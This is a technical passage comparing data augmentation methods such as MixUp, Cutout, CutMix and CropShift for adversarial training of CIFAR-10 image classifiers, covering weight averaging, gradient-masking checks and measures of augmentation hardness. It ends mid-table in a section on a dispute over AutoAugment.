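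A mixed label changes how the attack in step 3 can raise the loss. With an ordinary label, PGD can raise it only by lowering the probability of the correct class. With a label of 0.75 ship and 0.25 frog, the cross-entropy loss has its minimum, 0.56, when the network outputs exactly those two probabilities. The loss rises to 0.69 if the perturbation pushes the output to an even split, and to 0.79 if it makes the network 95% sure of the ship. The attack can therefore also raise the loss by making the network overconfident, and the weight update then trains the network to resist that too.

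Rebuffi and colleagues used TRADES instead of plain PGD training. They adapted its loss to

$$L_{ce}\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \beta \, D_{KL}\big(f(x' + \delta'),\, f(x')\big), \qquad \delta' = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{KL}\big(f(x' + \delta),\, y'\big)$$

Here *x*′ is the augmented image, *y*′ its possibly mixed label, and *f* the network's output probabilities. *L*_ce is the cross-entropy loss, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term trains the network to predict *y*′ for the unperturbed augmented image. The second, weighted by β, trains it to give nearly the same output when the perturbation is added. The mixed label appears only in the first term.

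Their formula for δ′ doesn't match their description of the experiments. In the formula, the attack moves the output away from the label *y*′, but in the description it moves the output away from the network's own prediction on the unperturbed image, as in the original TRADES. Anyone reproducing the result would need to check the published code.

### Why the augmentation comes before the attack

Augmenting images after the attack, rather than before it, damages the perturbations, because PGD tunes each perturbation to one particular image.

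When MixUp, Cutout or CutMix is applied after PGD, the network trains against a weaker attack than the one it will meet in the test. If MixUp gives a ship picture a weight of 0.75 and a frog picture a weight of 0.25, a PGD change of 8/255 to every ship pixel shrinks to 6/255. The blend also adds a change of 2/255 that PGD computed for the frog, which will be close to random noise for the ship. Cutout erases the perturbation inside the hole, so a 16 by 16 hole in a 32 by 32 image removes a quarter of the changed pixels. CutMix weakens the attack least because every pixel keeps a change of the full size, but PGD computed those changes for the two original pictures, not the combined one.

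Rebuffi and colleagues report that augmenting images before the attack was significantly better than augmenting them afterwards, but give no figures. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) give figures in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*. They trained a small 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD at 8/255, and compared applying each operation before the attack with applying it after.

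| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra augmentation | 74.91% | 42.13% |
| MixUp after the attack | 73.98% | 39.87% |
| MixUp before the attack | 62.66% | 40.89% |
| Cutout after the attack | 69.72% | 27.61% |
| Cutout before the attack | 70.10% | 36.49% |
| CutMix after the attack | 72.15% | 40.61% |
| CutMix before the attack | 62.63% | 40.72% |

Using the right order raises Cutout's score by nine points and MixUp's by one point. It makes no measurable difference for CutMix, which fits the observation that CutMix leaves the perturbation at full size. Applying MixUp or CutMix first also lowers clean accuracy by around ten points and the score under the single-step FGSM attack by two to three points.

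This experiment clearly supports the recommended order for only one of the three operations. None of the six augmented networks matched the plain one's accuracy under PGD. The heavy loss of clean accuracy suggests that the network was too small to fit mixed images under attack, and a later section covers the effect of network size. Cutout may also have suffered because Huang and colleagues drew the hole size at random from a Beta distribution instead of fixing it, so some holes could have been very large.

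The PGD column is a safer guide than the CW results, which appear to show a much bigger advantage for augmenting first. With CutMix, accuracy under 20 steps of CW was 48.35% in that order and 44.14% in the other. The 48.35% is higher than the same network's 42.95% under one step of FGSM, so the CW attack was probably not working properly.

### The early failure

In 2020, Rice and colleagues tested whether Cutout and MixUp could prevent robust overfitting. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 for both training and testing. They tried Cutout squares with sides from 2 to 20 pixels, of which 14 worked best, and MixUp α values from 0.2 to 2.0, of which 1.4 worked best.

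They reported errors, and their best robust error was 46.7% with Cutout and 46.3% with MixUp, against 46.7% for the plain network at its best checkpoint. Converted to accuracies, the results were:

| Training | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training | Clean, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% (checkpoint chosen on held-out images) | 81.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.6% |
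| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% | 81.0% |

Cutout and MixUp both reduced overfitting. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, networks lost 2.1 points with Cutout and 2.8 with MixUp, compared with 8.2 for plain adversarial training of a wider network. But their final checkpoints were still worse than the plain network's early-stopped checkpoint, and with early stopping neither operation had a real advantage. Rice and colleagues report that mild settings did not prevent overfitting, while strong ones restricted the network so much that it learned less.

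MixUp's 0.4-point lead at the best checkpoint is probably luck. Its accuracy varied far more from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over the last five epochs, and the best checkpoint in this table is the one that did best on the test set itself. Picking the highest of 200 noisy values favours the method with the noisiest accuracy. The noise also explains why the gap between best and final checkpoint was larger for MixUp than for Cutout, even though MixUp hardly overfitted. Rice and colleagues saw its robust test error fall steadily over training.

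The one benefit that remains after these objections is Cutout's clean accuracy, which was almost two percentage points higher than the plain network's at the same robust accuracy. This gain attracted little attention because the experiment was a test of robustness.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* also concluded in 2020 that no augmentation beyond pad-and-crop helped. This result is more surprising because the paper had introduced weight averaging into adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on that paper, say that it did not investigate augmentation thoroughly.

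### The comparison on a wide residual network

Rebuffi and colleagues kept everything fixed except the augmentation and the weight averaging. They trained their main network, WRN-28-10 (36 million parameters), with the adapted TRADES loss for 400 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after two-thirds of the epochs. The decay rate τ of the weight average was 0.999. MixUp used α = 0.2, Cutout used a 16 by 16 square filled with the dataset's mean colour, and CutMix used a square patch whose share of the image was drawn uniformly at random.

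For each setting they trained two networks and selected the checkpoint of each with the highest accuracy under 40-step PGD on 1,024 held-out training images. They kept the network that did better on those same images. The final test combined three strong attacks: the two adaptive versions of PGD from AutoAttack, with five restarts each, and MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class separately, with ten restarts of 200 steps. They counted a network as robust on an image only if it classified the image correctly under all three attacks.

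The table collects their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Some of the entries need explaining, and the explanations follow.

| Training | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation at all | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.5 |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.8 |
| MixUp | below pad-and-crop | 55.62% | up to 5.8, depending on α |
| Cutout | about 53.7% (estimate) | about 55.7% (estimate) | 2.05 |
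| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | 5.0 |

The 55.62% for MixUp comes from the paper's appendix. The main text reports a lead of 0.91 points over pad-and-crop, which implies 55.35%. The difference is too small to matter.

Cutout's robust accuracy appears only as a point on a plot, in the same group as CutMix and above MixUp, so with averaging it lies between MixUp's 55.6% and CutMix's 57.5%. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, reports that averaging improved Cutout by 2.05 points. Since Cutout without averaging roughly matched pad-and-crop, the estimate in the table adds 2.05 points to pad-and-crop's accuracy without averaging. This estimate is at the bottom of the possible range.

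The CutMix figure without averaging is also calculated from other results. In a test described below, a pair of CutMix networks reached 56.35%, which Rebuffi and colleagues report as 3.82 points better than a single one. The single network therefore reached 52.53%, 1.1 points below pad-and-crop, so anyone who tested CutMix without averaging would have concluded that it failed.

With averaging, CutMix also improved clean accuracy, from 84.32% to 86.09%. Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten networks with pad-and-crop and ten with CutMix, and measured robust accuracies of 54.44 ± 0.39% and 57.50 ± 0.24%. The gain of 3.06 points is far more than the variation between runs. MixUp's lead of about one point is much less certain, because it is only two or three times that variation and rests on the better of two networks.

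The column without averaging reproduces the 2020 results of Rice and colleagues, so this comparison doesn't contradict them. The column with averaging adds results they did not have. None of the experiments in this section include Random Erasing. Li and Spratling tested CropShift together with their ideas about hardness and diversity, which the next section covers.

### Why averaging the weights helps

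Rebuffi and colleagues began with the training curves. After the learning-rate cut, the robust accuracy of the pad-and-crop network fell, and its running average followed it down more slowly. The CutMix and MixUp networks held steady after the cut, and their averages kept rising until the end of training. Cutout still overfitted. (Every average dips briefly just after the cut, because for a while it combines weights from before and after it that differ a great deal.)

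Their explanation is that a weight average acts like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. An ensemble works well if its members are about equally good and make different mistakes. Overfitting makes the members from later in training worse than the earlier ones, so an augmentation that prevents overfitting keeps them about equally good.

They tested the ensemble idea directly by training two networks from scratch and averaging their predictions. The pair reached 55.69% with pad-and-crop, against 54.44% for a single network, and 56.35% with CutMix, against 52.53% for a single network. They conclude that CutMix produces more varied networks, which therefore gain more from being combined.

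That comparison probably overstates the difference. The single pad-and-crop network scored 54.44% with weight averaging, while the single CutMix network's 52.53% is clearly a score without it. If the pair of pad-and-crop networks also did not use averaging, the fair starting point is 53.66%, and the pair gains 2.0 points instead of 1.25. CutMix's gain is then nearly twice as large, rather than three times as large.

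They also compared three snapshots of the network from a single run without averaging, saved at training steps 34,000, 36,000 and 38,000, all after the learning-rate cut. The snapshots had practically identical robust accuracies (53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%), but they made different errors. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right, which is close to a fifth of its errors.

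To see how averaging could remove such errors, suppose that on some perturbed image one snapshot scores the correct class 2 points above its strongest rival, while another scores it 1 point below. The first snapshot is right and the second wrong. The average of the two margins is +0.5, so the ensemble is right. Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs if

$$f\Big(x;\, \tfrac{\theta_1 + \theta_2}{2}\Big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f(x; \theta_1) + \tfrac{1}{2} f(x; \theta_2)$$

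that is, if the output changes in a straight line as the weights move from one snapshot to the other. Rebuffi and colleagues justify this by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. The formula needs linearity in the weights, though, which is a different property from responding linearly to small changes in the image, and they did not measure it.

The 888 errors are also a slightly misleading measure of what goes into the average. At a decay rate of 0.999, weights more than 2,000 steps old contribute only about 13.5% of it, so the average barely mixes snapshots that far apart. Snapshots a few hundred steps apart would be more relevant and are presumably more alike.

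The best evidence for the explanation is a sweep over the decay rate τ. A higher rate averages over more steps, which helps if the extra snapshots are good and hurts if they have deteriorated. CutMix networks kept improving up to 0.999, the highest rate in the sweep, while pad-and-crop networks peaked at 0.9925. The average covers roughly 1/(1 − τ) steps and an epoch here has about 96 steps, so CutMix benefited from averaging over about ten epochs and pad-and-crop over only about one and a half.

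The headline comparison used a decay rate of 0.999 for every method, which suits CutMix but not the pad-and-crop baseline. At its own best decay rate, the baseline would score somewhat above 54.44%, and CutMix's lead would be somewhat less than three points. A practitioner who adds weight averaging to a recipe without mixing should try a shorter average first.

One result doesn't fit the hypothesis that averaging helps more when overfitting is mild. The network trained without any augmentation, not even cropping, should overfit most, yet averaging raised its robust accuracy by 7.5 points, more than for any other method. Rebuffi and colleagues give the two accuracies behind this gain only as reference values and do not discuss them. Perhaps the network reached its best accuracy early, when the learning rate was still high and the weights were changing quickly, so averaging removed a lot of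 noise. Part of MixUp's large gain may have the same cause, since Rice and colleagues saw noisy training with MixUp. Rebuffi and colleagues also cite another explanation, that averaging finds weights around which the adversarial loss is flatter, and flat regions generalise better to new images. Their experiments cannot distinguish this from the ensemble explanation, and both could be true.

### Why MixUp trails the patching operations

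MixUp and CutMix both prevent the late decline in robust accuracy and produce soft labels, so neither property explains the two-point gap between them. The sweeps over strength give some initial evidence about the cause.

With weight averaging, MixUp reached 55.61% at α = 0.1, 55.62% at 0.2, 55.27% at 0.5 and 53.75% at 1.4, where it was worse than pad-and-crop. At the best setting, 0.2, about two-thirds of the mixed images take at least 90% of their weight from one original, so MixUp helps only when the mixing is very weak.

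Cutout and CutMix, by contrast, work best when they alter a large part of the picture. Rebuffi and colleagues varied the side of the square from 2 to 30 pixels, keeping the size fixed in each run, and both operations did best at about 20. (An earlier version of the study gives 18 for Cutout.) A 20 by 20 square that may extend past the border covers 285 of the 1,024 pixels on average, or 28% of the picture, compared with 19% for the usual 16 by 16.

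Rebuffi and colleagues point out that the MixUp results contradict the 2020 recommendation of α = 1.4. The likely reason is that Rice and colleagues were looking for a setting that still worked at the end of 200 epochs. Strong blending suppresses overfitting well, which matters a great deal without early stopping or averaging, but when both are used it mostly lowers accuracy.

Rebuffi and colleagues offer two explanations. One is a trade-off: a small α gives images so close to the originals that the network overfits, and a large α gives images so far from real photographs that it underfits. Adversarial training is already prone to underfitting because the network has to classify a whole neighbourhood around each image correctly. The trade-off explains why MixUp has to be weak, but not why CutMix can be strong, since a ship picture with a frog patch pasted in doesn't look like a real photograph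 either.

Rebuffi and colleagues' other explanation concerns low-level features, the edges and textures that the first layers of a network respond to. MixUp disturbs these features throughout the image, whereas Cutout and CutMix leave them intact within each region. If robust networks depend on such features, an augmentation for adversarial training should preserve them. Rebuffi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their support for it is indirect.

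The support comes from RandAugment, an automatic scheme that applies *N* randomly chosen edits, such as rotations or changes of brightness, at a common strength *M*. Used as it stands, it gave 55.46% robust accuracy with weight averaging, about the same as MixUp. They then trained a separate network with each of its 15 edits alone, at strengths 3 and 5, and compared the robust accuracies with the median of all 15. The three edits they singled out as harmful were:

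| Edit | What it does | Difference from median, *M* = 3 | Difference from median, *M* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | replaces every colour with its opposite | −6.84 points | −5.18 points |
| Posterize | reduces the number of colour levels | −0.59 points | −4.20 points |
| Solarize | inverts only the bright pixels | −2.15 points | +0.49 points |

The other 12 edits stayed within about 1.2 points of the median. Removing these three from RandAugment raised its robust accuracy to 56.51%. Combining the reduced set with CutMix gave 58.09%, 0.59 points more than CutMix alone. That gain is small compared with the variation between runs, and it comes from the best of 12 combinations of *N* and *M*.

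Only the result for Invert is beyond doubt. The comparison used the held-out images, and if there were again 1,024 of them, each measured accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The effect of Solarize also changes sign between the two strengths.

Invert fits the hypothesis poorly, however, because it keeps every edge in place at full strength and preserves fine texture. It only swaps light and dark, as in a photographic negative. This destroys the usual relation between colours and objects, such as blue above a ship and green around a frog. Posterize fits better because it flattens smooth shading into steps and so creates edges that were not in the photograph. The ablation shows that some edits to pixel values harm robust training much more than moving or hiding parts of the picture does, but it doesn't show that lost texture is the reason.

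A different measurement by Huang and colleagues seems to point the other way. They used the Fourier transform to split images into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), and found that adversarially trained networks rely mainly on the coarse patterns. When they kept only the lowest frequencies, the central 16 by 16 block of the 32 by 32 spectrum, clean accuracy fell only from 76.67% to 74.18%, and accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 43.12% to 46.12%. During training, the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency content in the network's first layer grew from 1.00 to 6.36, compared with 1.01 to 2.03 for a normally trained network.

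They use this to explain the poor results of all three operations, arguing that Cutout removes some of the coarse information and that MixUp and CutMix encourage the network to use fine detail. They took the claim about MixUp and CutMix from earlier work and did not check it on their own augmented networks. The rise in robust accuracy after filtering may also be partly an artefact. In the same test, trimming only the outermost frequencies raised accuracy under the CW attack from 39.78% to 61.06%, which suggests that the filter was disrupting the attack.

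If robust networks depend mostly on coarse patterns, the loss of fine texture under MixUp should matter little to them. MixUp also weakens coarse and fine patterns equally, because the Fourier transform of a blend is the blend of the Fourier transforms, with the same weights. The two accounts can both be true, since an edge has both coarse and fine components and Rebuffi and colleagues do not define low-level features by frequency, but the two studies do not support each other.

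A third possible explanation is variety. Rebuffi and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each operation and found each image's nearest neighbour, using a measure of visual similarity taken from a trained network. The nearest neighbour was an ordinary training image for 95.9% of MixUp images, 94.2% of Cutout images and 84.0% of CutMix images. They suggest that CutMix does better because its images differ more from the training set. This doesn't explain why Cutout beats MixUp, since their scores are nearly the same.

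A direct test of the low-level hypothesis would have to damage texture without changing anything else. One way would be to mix two images through a grid of square cells, taking each cell whole from one image or the other, and to shrink the cells from 16 pixels wide to 8, 4, 2 and 1 while keeping the label and each image's share fixed. Large cells resemble CutMix, and single-pixel cells destroy nearly all local texture. If robust accuracy fell steadily as the cells shrank, with weight averaging and several runs per size, the hypothesis would have real support. The reverse experiment would blend only the coarse parts of two images and keep the fine detail of one, which should improve MixUp's robust accuracy if the problem is lost texture. Neither Rebuffi and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues ran either experiment.

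### Checks for gradient masking

Soft labels produced most of the false robustness in the tests without adversarial training. CutMix uses soft labels, so any gain from it needs the same scrutiny when it is combined with adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues ran several checks on their CutMix networks.

They first applied AutoAttack in stages, running each attack only on the images that had survived the previous ones. The WRN-28-10 network had 61.01% robust accuracy after the first attack, PGD with adaptive steps on the cross-entropy loss. A second version of PGD, which targets particular wrong classes, lowered this to 57.61%. Neither FAB nor the gradient-free Square Attack found any more adversarial examples, so one of the usual warning signs of gradient masking was absent.

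The drop from the first stage to the last was 3.4 points for this network and 2.6 for a much larger one, WRN-70-16, also trained with CutMix. An existing pad-and-crop network of the larger size lost 2.2. CutMix may therefore inflate robust accuracy measured with a plain cross-entropy attack by a few tenths of a point, which is far smaller than the collapse of Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network.

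Their remaining checks used only the larger CutMix network:

- With limits from zero up to 64/255, robust accuracy fell gradually as the limit grew, as it should if the attack is working.
- With 5 to 1,000 attack steps, the measured accuracy stopped changing after about 50, so their 100-step attacks had converged.
- Around the first two test images, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its strongest rival changed smoothly in the direction of the attack and in a random direction.

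Two images are very weak evidence, and Rebuffi and colleagues say that such plots are hard to interpret. The staged attack and the step count are much stronger evidence. Their combination of three attacks was also about as strict as AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where the smaller network's robust accuracy was 57.50% under their combination and 57.61% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 their combination was more lenient, and robust accuracy for the same two sizes of CutMix network was 0.7 and 0.8 points lower under AutoAttack.

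The MixUp and Cutout networks did not go through the staged test. Their scores come from the same three strong attacks, which all use gradients, so the one obvious missing check is a gradient-free attack on the MixUp network.

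## Choosing how strong and how varied the augmentation should be

In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, MixUp worked best when it barely changed the images, while Cutout and CutMix worked best when they altered more than a quarter of the image. These settings are hard to compare because a MixUp α of 0.2 and a 20 by 20 square are on different scales. In 2023, Li and Spratling proposed a common scale for the strength of an augmentation, which they call hardness. They distinguish it from diversity, the number of different images an augmentation can produce at a given hardness. They advise matching the hardness to the network and making the diversity as great as possible.

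They applied this advice in a mixture of augmentations that includes CropShift and Random Erasing. On CIFAR-10, without weight averaging, the mixture beat pad-and-crop by 2.5 points under AutoAttack. CropShift accounts for about 0.6 points of that gain.

### A common scale for strength

To measure hardness, Li and Spratling take a network that has had adversarial training on unaugmented images. They attack it on the ordinary test images, then apply the augmentation to those images and attack it again. Hardness is the ratio of the two robust accuracies:

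$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{Robustness}(M, D_{\text{test}})}{\text{Robustness}(M, D'_{\text{test}})}$$

*M* is the network, *D*_test the original test images and *D*′_test the same images after augmentation. An augmentation that leaves robust accuracy unchanged has a hardness of 1, and the value rises as the augmented images become easier to attack. Li and Spratling used WRN-34-1, a wide residual network with 34 layers and a tenth of the width of WRN-34-10. Its robust accuracy on the original images was 46.93% under PGD-50 at 8/255. If an augmentation lowers this to 30%, its hardness is 46.93 / 30 = 1.56.

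They then set seven target accuracies between 45% and 15% and looked for the strengths at which each operation came close to them.

| Level | Robust accuracy on edited images | Hardness | CropShift strength | Side of Cutout square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.04 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.17 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 35% | 1.34 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 30% | 1.56 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.87 | 12 | 13 |
| 6 | 20% | 2.34 | 15 | 15 |
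| 7 | 15% | 3.12 | 18 | 18 |

The Cutout in this table always stays inside the image, unlike the original version, so the side length fixes the amount that disappears.

CropShift at strength 9 and an 11 by 11 Cutout have the same hardness, although CropShift removes 26% to 28% of the image and Cutout only 12%. This is probably because CropShift removes rows and columns from the edges, where CIFAR-10 images mostly show background, while a Cutout square often covers part of the object. The number of pixels removed is therefore a poor basis for matching the hardness of two operations.

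### Three phases as hardness grows

Li and Spratling trained the small network for 200 epochs with one operation at one level of hardness in each run. They tested twelve operations, including Cutout, CropShift, shears, rotations, shifts and colour changes. They applied the operation to a random half of the images and averaged the results of five runs. To keep diversity from affecting the comparison, they chose the position of the Cutout square, and the crop and shift for CropShift, at random at the start of training and kept them fixed.

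Robust overfitting shrank as hardness grew. Clean and robust accuracy at the end of training passed through up to three phases:

1. Both rise. Only some operations showed this phase, such as CropShift at levels 1 and 2.
2. Clean accuracy falls while robust accuracy keeps rising.
3. Both fall.

Li and Spratling explain the phases by model capacity. They treat adversarial training as standard training with an added penalty on steep gradients, so the network has to both fit the images and keep its output smooth around them. At first it has capacity to spare, and more complex data helps. Later it can no longer fit the edited images and clean accuracy drops, but it also overfits less. The reduced overfitting outweighs this drop at first, but not beyond some point.

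The evidence for the third phase comes from a second experiment, in which Li and Spratling stacked edits on top of pad-and-crop and flips. They started with a small Cutout square, then used a larger one, and then two much heavier recipes, AutoAugment and TrivialAugment. AutoAugment is a fixed list of edit sequences that an automatic search found for standard training, and TrivialAugment applies one random edit at a random strength. Both recipes also include a 16 by 16 Cutout. Diversity also grew along this sequence, but Li and Spratling argue that it cannot have caused the decline, because diversity on its own improves both accuracies.

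The decline is clear in the small network under AutoAttack. At the best checkpoint, clean and robust accuracy were 78.37% and 45.11% with pad-and-crop, 74.59% and 42.62% with AutoAugment, and 73.19% and 42.06% with TrivialAugment. TrivialAugment had almost no robust overfitting, losing 0.14 points of robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints compared with 1.26 for pad-and-crop, but it was still two to three points less robust at both. An augmentation that is too hard for the network also produces a small gap between checkpoints, so a small gap doesn't show that the augmentation is good.

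### Three kinds of variety

Li and Spratling varied diversity in three ways while trying to hold hardness constant.

In one experiment, each image was edited with one operation picked at random from a pool of up to ten. The operations in each pool were roughly equal in hardness, and Cutout and CropShift were left out. Larger pools gave higher clean and robust accuracy at the end of training and less robust overfitting. The effect was stronger when the operations were harder.

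They tested the effect of more positions by comparing fixed-position versions of Cutout and CropShift with the ordinary versions, which choose a new position each time. An 11 by 11 square fits inside a 32 by 32 image in 22 × 22 = 484 places. At almost every level, the random versions ended with higher clean and robust accuracy and a much smaller gap between checkpoints. This is the clearest of the three tests, because the size of the edit does not change. A plausible reason for the random versions' advantage is that a fixed square turns each photograph into only one other, which the network can memorise as easily as the original.

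They varied the strength of each augmentation by replacing a fixed level 4 with a random level from 3 to 5, 2 to 6, or 1 to 7. Wider ranges reduced overfitting and raised robust accuracy for fixed-position Cutout, fixed-position CropShift and rotation, but made no clear difference to robustness for the others. Clean accuracy rose for almost every augmentation. The average level stays at 4, but the levels are not evenly spaced, so average hardness rises from 1.56 for the fixed level to 1.78 for the widest range. The extra hardness might explain some of the gain in robustness, but it would usually lower clean accuracy.

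The two terms come from research on standard training. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used them in *AugMax*, a study of resistance to common corruptions. They hold that training images need to be both varied and hard, so their method mixes several random edits and searches for the mixing weights that raise the network's loss the most. Li and Spratling agree about variety but disagree about hardness, because in their adversarial training experiments too much of it reduced accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since AugMax improved little on purely random mixing until Wang, Xiao and colleagues redesigned the network's normalisation layers. They attributed this to images so varied that a network might need more capacity to handle them.

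### Where the scale fails

Changing the strength of the colours and shifting the picture sideways or up and down did not follow the pattern. At level 3, both suddenly gave the same robust accuracy and overfitting as training without augmentation. Raising the strength of the shifts had no consistent effect at any level.

Li and Spratling think the colour edit loses variety at level 3 because it turns nearly every picture grey. They explain that the shifts behave as they do because the object usually sits in the centre, so a shift removes some background and adds a black strip, and a larger shift mostly widens the strip. They accept that these exceptions reveal a defect in the measure and leave the problem to later work.

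The defect seems to lie in the formula, which measures how an edit affects a network that has never seen it. But training depends on how hard the edited images are to fit once the network sees them all the time. A black strip may confuse a network at first but cause it no difficulty after a few epochs. The measure also needs one correct label for each image, so it does not carry over directly to CutMix and MixUp, which Li and Spratling did not calibrate. Hardness is useful for finding comparable starting values for different operations, though the final choice still requires training networks under the same settings as the final run and comparing them on held-out images. The strengths in the table come from training that edited half of the images, and they would be harsher if every image were edited.

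### The full scheme under AutoAttack

Li and Spratling combined their findings in a scheme called Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness, or IDBH. For CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer residual network (PreAct ResNet-18), it edits each image in four steps:

1. Mirror the image half the time.
2. Apply CropShift with a random strength from 1 to 10, or skip it one time in eleven.
3. Apply one edit from a set of nine that change colour, contrast, sharpness or shape.
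4. Apply Random Erasing to a rectangle covering 2% to 33% of the image.

They kept the third step fairly weak because getting the extra hardness from CropShift instead produces many more possible images. They chose the settings by training a network for each of the 80 combinations in a grid.

Each method in the comparison was trained three times using ten-step PGD at 8/255, with every image augmented, and tested with AutoAttack. The strengths of Cutout and CutMix were tuned for the network, and CutMix was trained for longer because it converges more slowly. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations.

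| Augmentation | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop and flips | 82.50% | 48.21 ± 0.57% | 42.46 ± 0.23% |
| Cutout, 20 by 20 | 83.35% | 49.18 ± 0.11% | 47.75 ± 0.54% |
| CutMix | 82.47% | 49.73 ± 0.33% | 48.09 ± 1.10% |
| AutoAugment | 83.41% | 49.15 ± 0.38% | 48.71 ± 0.22% |
| IDBH | 83.96% | 50.74 ± 0.06% | 49.99 ± 0.25% |

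At the final checkpoint, every method beats the pad-and-crop baseline by five to eight points, far more than the variation between runs. The gains are much smaller at the best checkpoint. Cutout's 1.0-point gain there is less than two standard deviations of the baseline, so with three runs it could be due to chance. The half-point difference between Cutout and CutMix means little. IDBH beats the baseline by 2.5 points and CutMix by 1.0 point, and its lead over CutMix is about three times CutMix's standard deviation.

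Li and Spratling nevertheless state that Cutout and CutMix fail to beat the baseline. They compare each method's final checkpoint with the baseline's best one, so Cutout's 47.75% and CutMix's 48.09% fall just short of 48.21%. That is the right comparison for deciding whether augmentation can replace early stopping, and IDBH's final checkpoint beats the baseline's best by 1.8 points. For someone who saves the best checkpoint anyway, the best checkpoints are the ones to compare. Those scores are slightly inflated for every method, because Li and Spratling picked the checkpoints by their PGD-10 accuracy on the test images.

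Li and Spratling found CutMix 1.5 points better than pad-and-crop, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues found it 1.1 points worse without weight averaging. The two studies used different networks, training losses and CutMix strengths. Rebuffi and colleagues drew the patch size uniformly, so the patch covers less than a tenth of the image about one time in ten. Li and Spratling's tuning led to α = 0.25, at which this happens about three times in ten. The results may differ because a gentler CutMix suits a smaller network.

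IDBH made its largest gain on SVHN, where robust accuracy rose from 47.48% to 54.56% at the best checkpoint and from 40.86% to 54.09% at the final one. Clean accuracy rose by three points. The SVHN baseline had no augmentation, so any sensible augmentation would probably have produced part of this gain.

### The shares of CropShift and Random Erasing

The direct test of CropShift replaces it with pad-and-crop inside IDBH, retuning the strength of pad-and-crop and leaving the other steps unchanged. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.74% to 50.15% at the best checkpoint and from 49.99% to 49.25% at the final one. With weight averaging, it fell by 0.59 and 0.48 points. CropShift did better in all four comparisons, and the difference is several times IDBH's standard deviation at the best checkpoint, so it is probably real. The difference is less than a quarter of IDBH's total gain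 over the baseline, and the rest comes from the other steps and the way they combine.

Evidence on Random Erasing is thinner, because Li and Spratling never removed it from this recipe or tested it alone. They did publish two versions of IDBH for the 18-layer network, and these differ only in how often the last step runs. The weak version erases a rectangle in half of the images and the strong version in all of them. Together they form a small experiment on the dose of Random Erasing:

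| Training | Images erased | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest weights | half | 84.98% | 50.34% | 48.94% |
| Latest weights | all | 83.96% | 50.74% | 49.99% |
| Averaged weights | half | 84.18% | 51.73% | 49.88% |
| Averaged weights | all | 82.98% | 51.49% | 50.77% |

Doubling the dose lowers clean accuracy by about one point and raises robust accuracy by about one point at the final checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, it raises robust accuracy by 0.4 points without weight averaging and not at all with it. This is the second of the three phases. A practitioner who uses early stopping and weight averaging should prefer the lower dose, which gives the same robustness and better clean accuracy. We can't tell from this experiment whether a dose of zero would be even better. On SVHN, the best setting in the grid search erased part of every image, with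 rectangles covering up to half of it.

### The right strength depends on the network

For Cutout, Li and Spratling tried every even window size from 4 by 4 to 28 by 28. The best was 8 by 8 on the small WRN-34-1 and 20 by 20 on the 18-layer network. On average, these windows hide about 5% and 28% of the image, allowing for the part that falls outside it. The best IDBH setting was also weaker on the small network, where it used CropShift strengths of only 1 to 5 and no Random Erasing.

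With pad-and-crop, the larger network loses 5.7 points of robust accuracy to overfitting and the smaller one only 1.3, so the smaller one has much less to gain from stronger augmentation. The best Cutout window for the smaller network raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by 0.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. AutoAugment, with the same settings on both networks, gained 0.9 points on the larger one and lost 2.5 on the smaller one, but IDBH, tuned separately for the smaller network, gained about one point there (46.15% against 45.11%).

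A strength copied from a paper that used a different network is therefore only a starting point, and the same goes for a different dataset. *AROID*, a later paper by Li and Spratling with Jianing Qiu, used the same 20 by 20 Cutout window on CIFAR-100. With WRN-34-10, clean accuracy fell from 61.44% to 59.04%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.98% to 27.51%. The same window had improved both on CIFAR-10 with the same network.

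### The AutoAugment dispute

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, reported that AutoAugment almost eliminates robust overfitting. At the end of training, the 18-layer network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100 at 8/255 was 44.86% with pad-and-crop, 49.95% with Cutout added and 55.18% with AutoAugment. These results contradicted two earlier studies in which AutoAugment did worse than the baseline.

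Li and Spratling repeated the training and saw the same rise under PGD. Under AutoAttack, the final AutoAugment network reached 48.71%, only half a point above the 48.21% of pad-and-crop with early stopping. The size of the gain depends on two choices, the attack and the checkpoint of the baseline:

| AutoAugment network | Pad-and-crop network | Attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| final, 55.18% | final, 44.86% | PGD-100 | 10.3 points |
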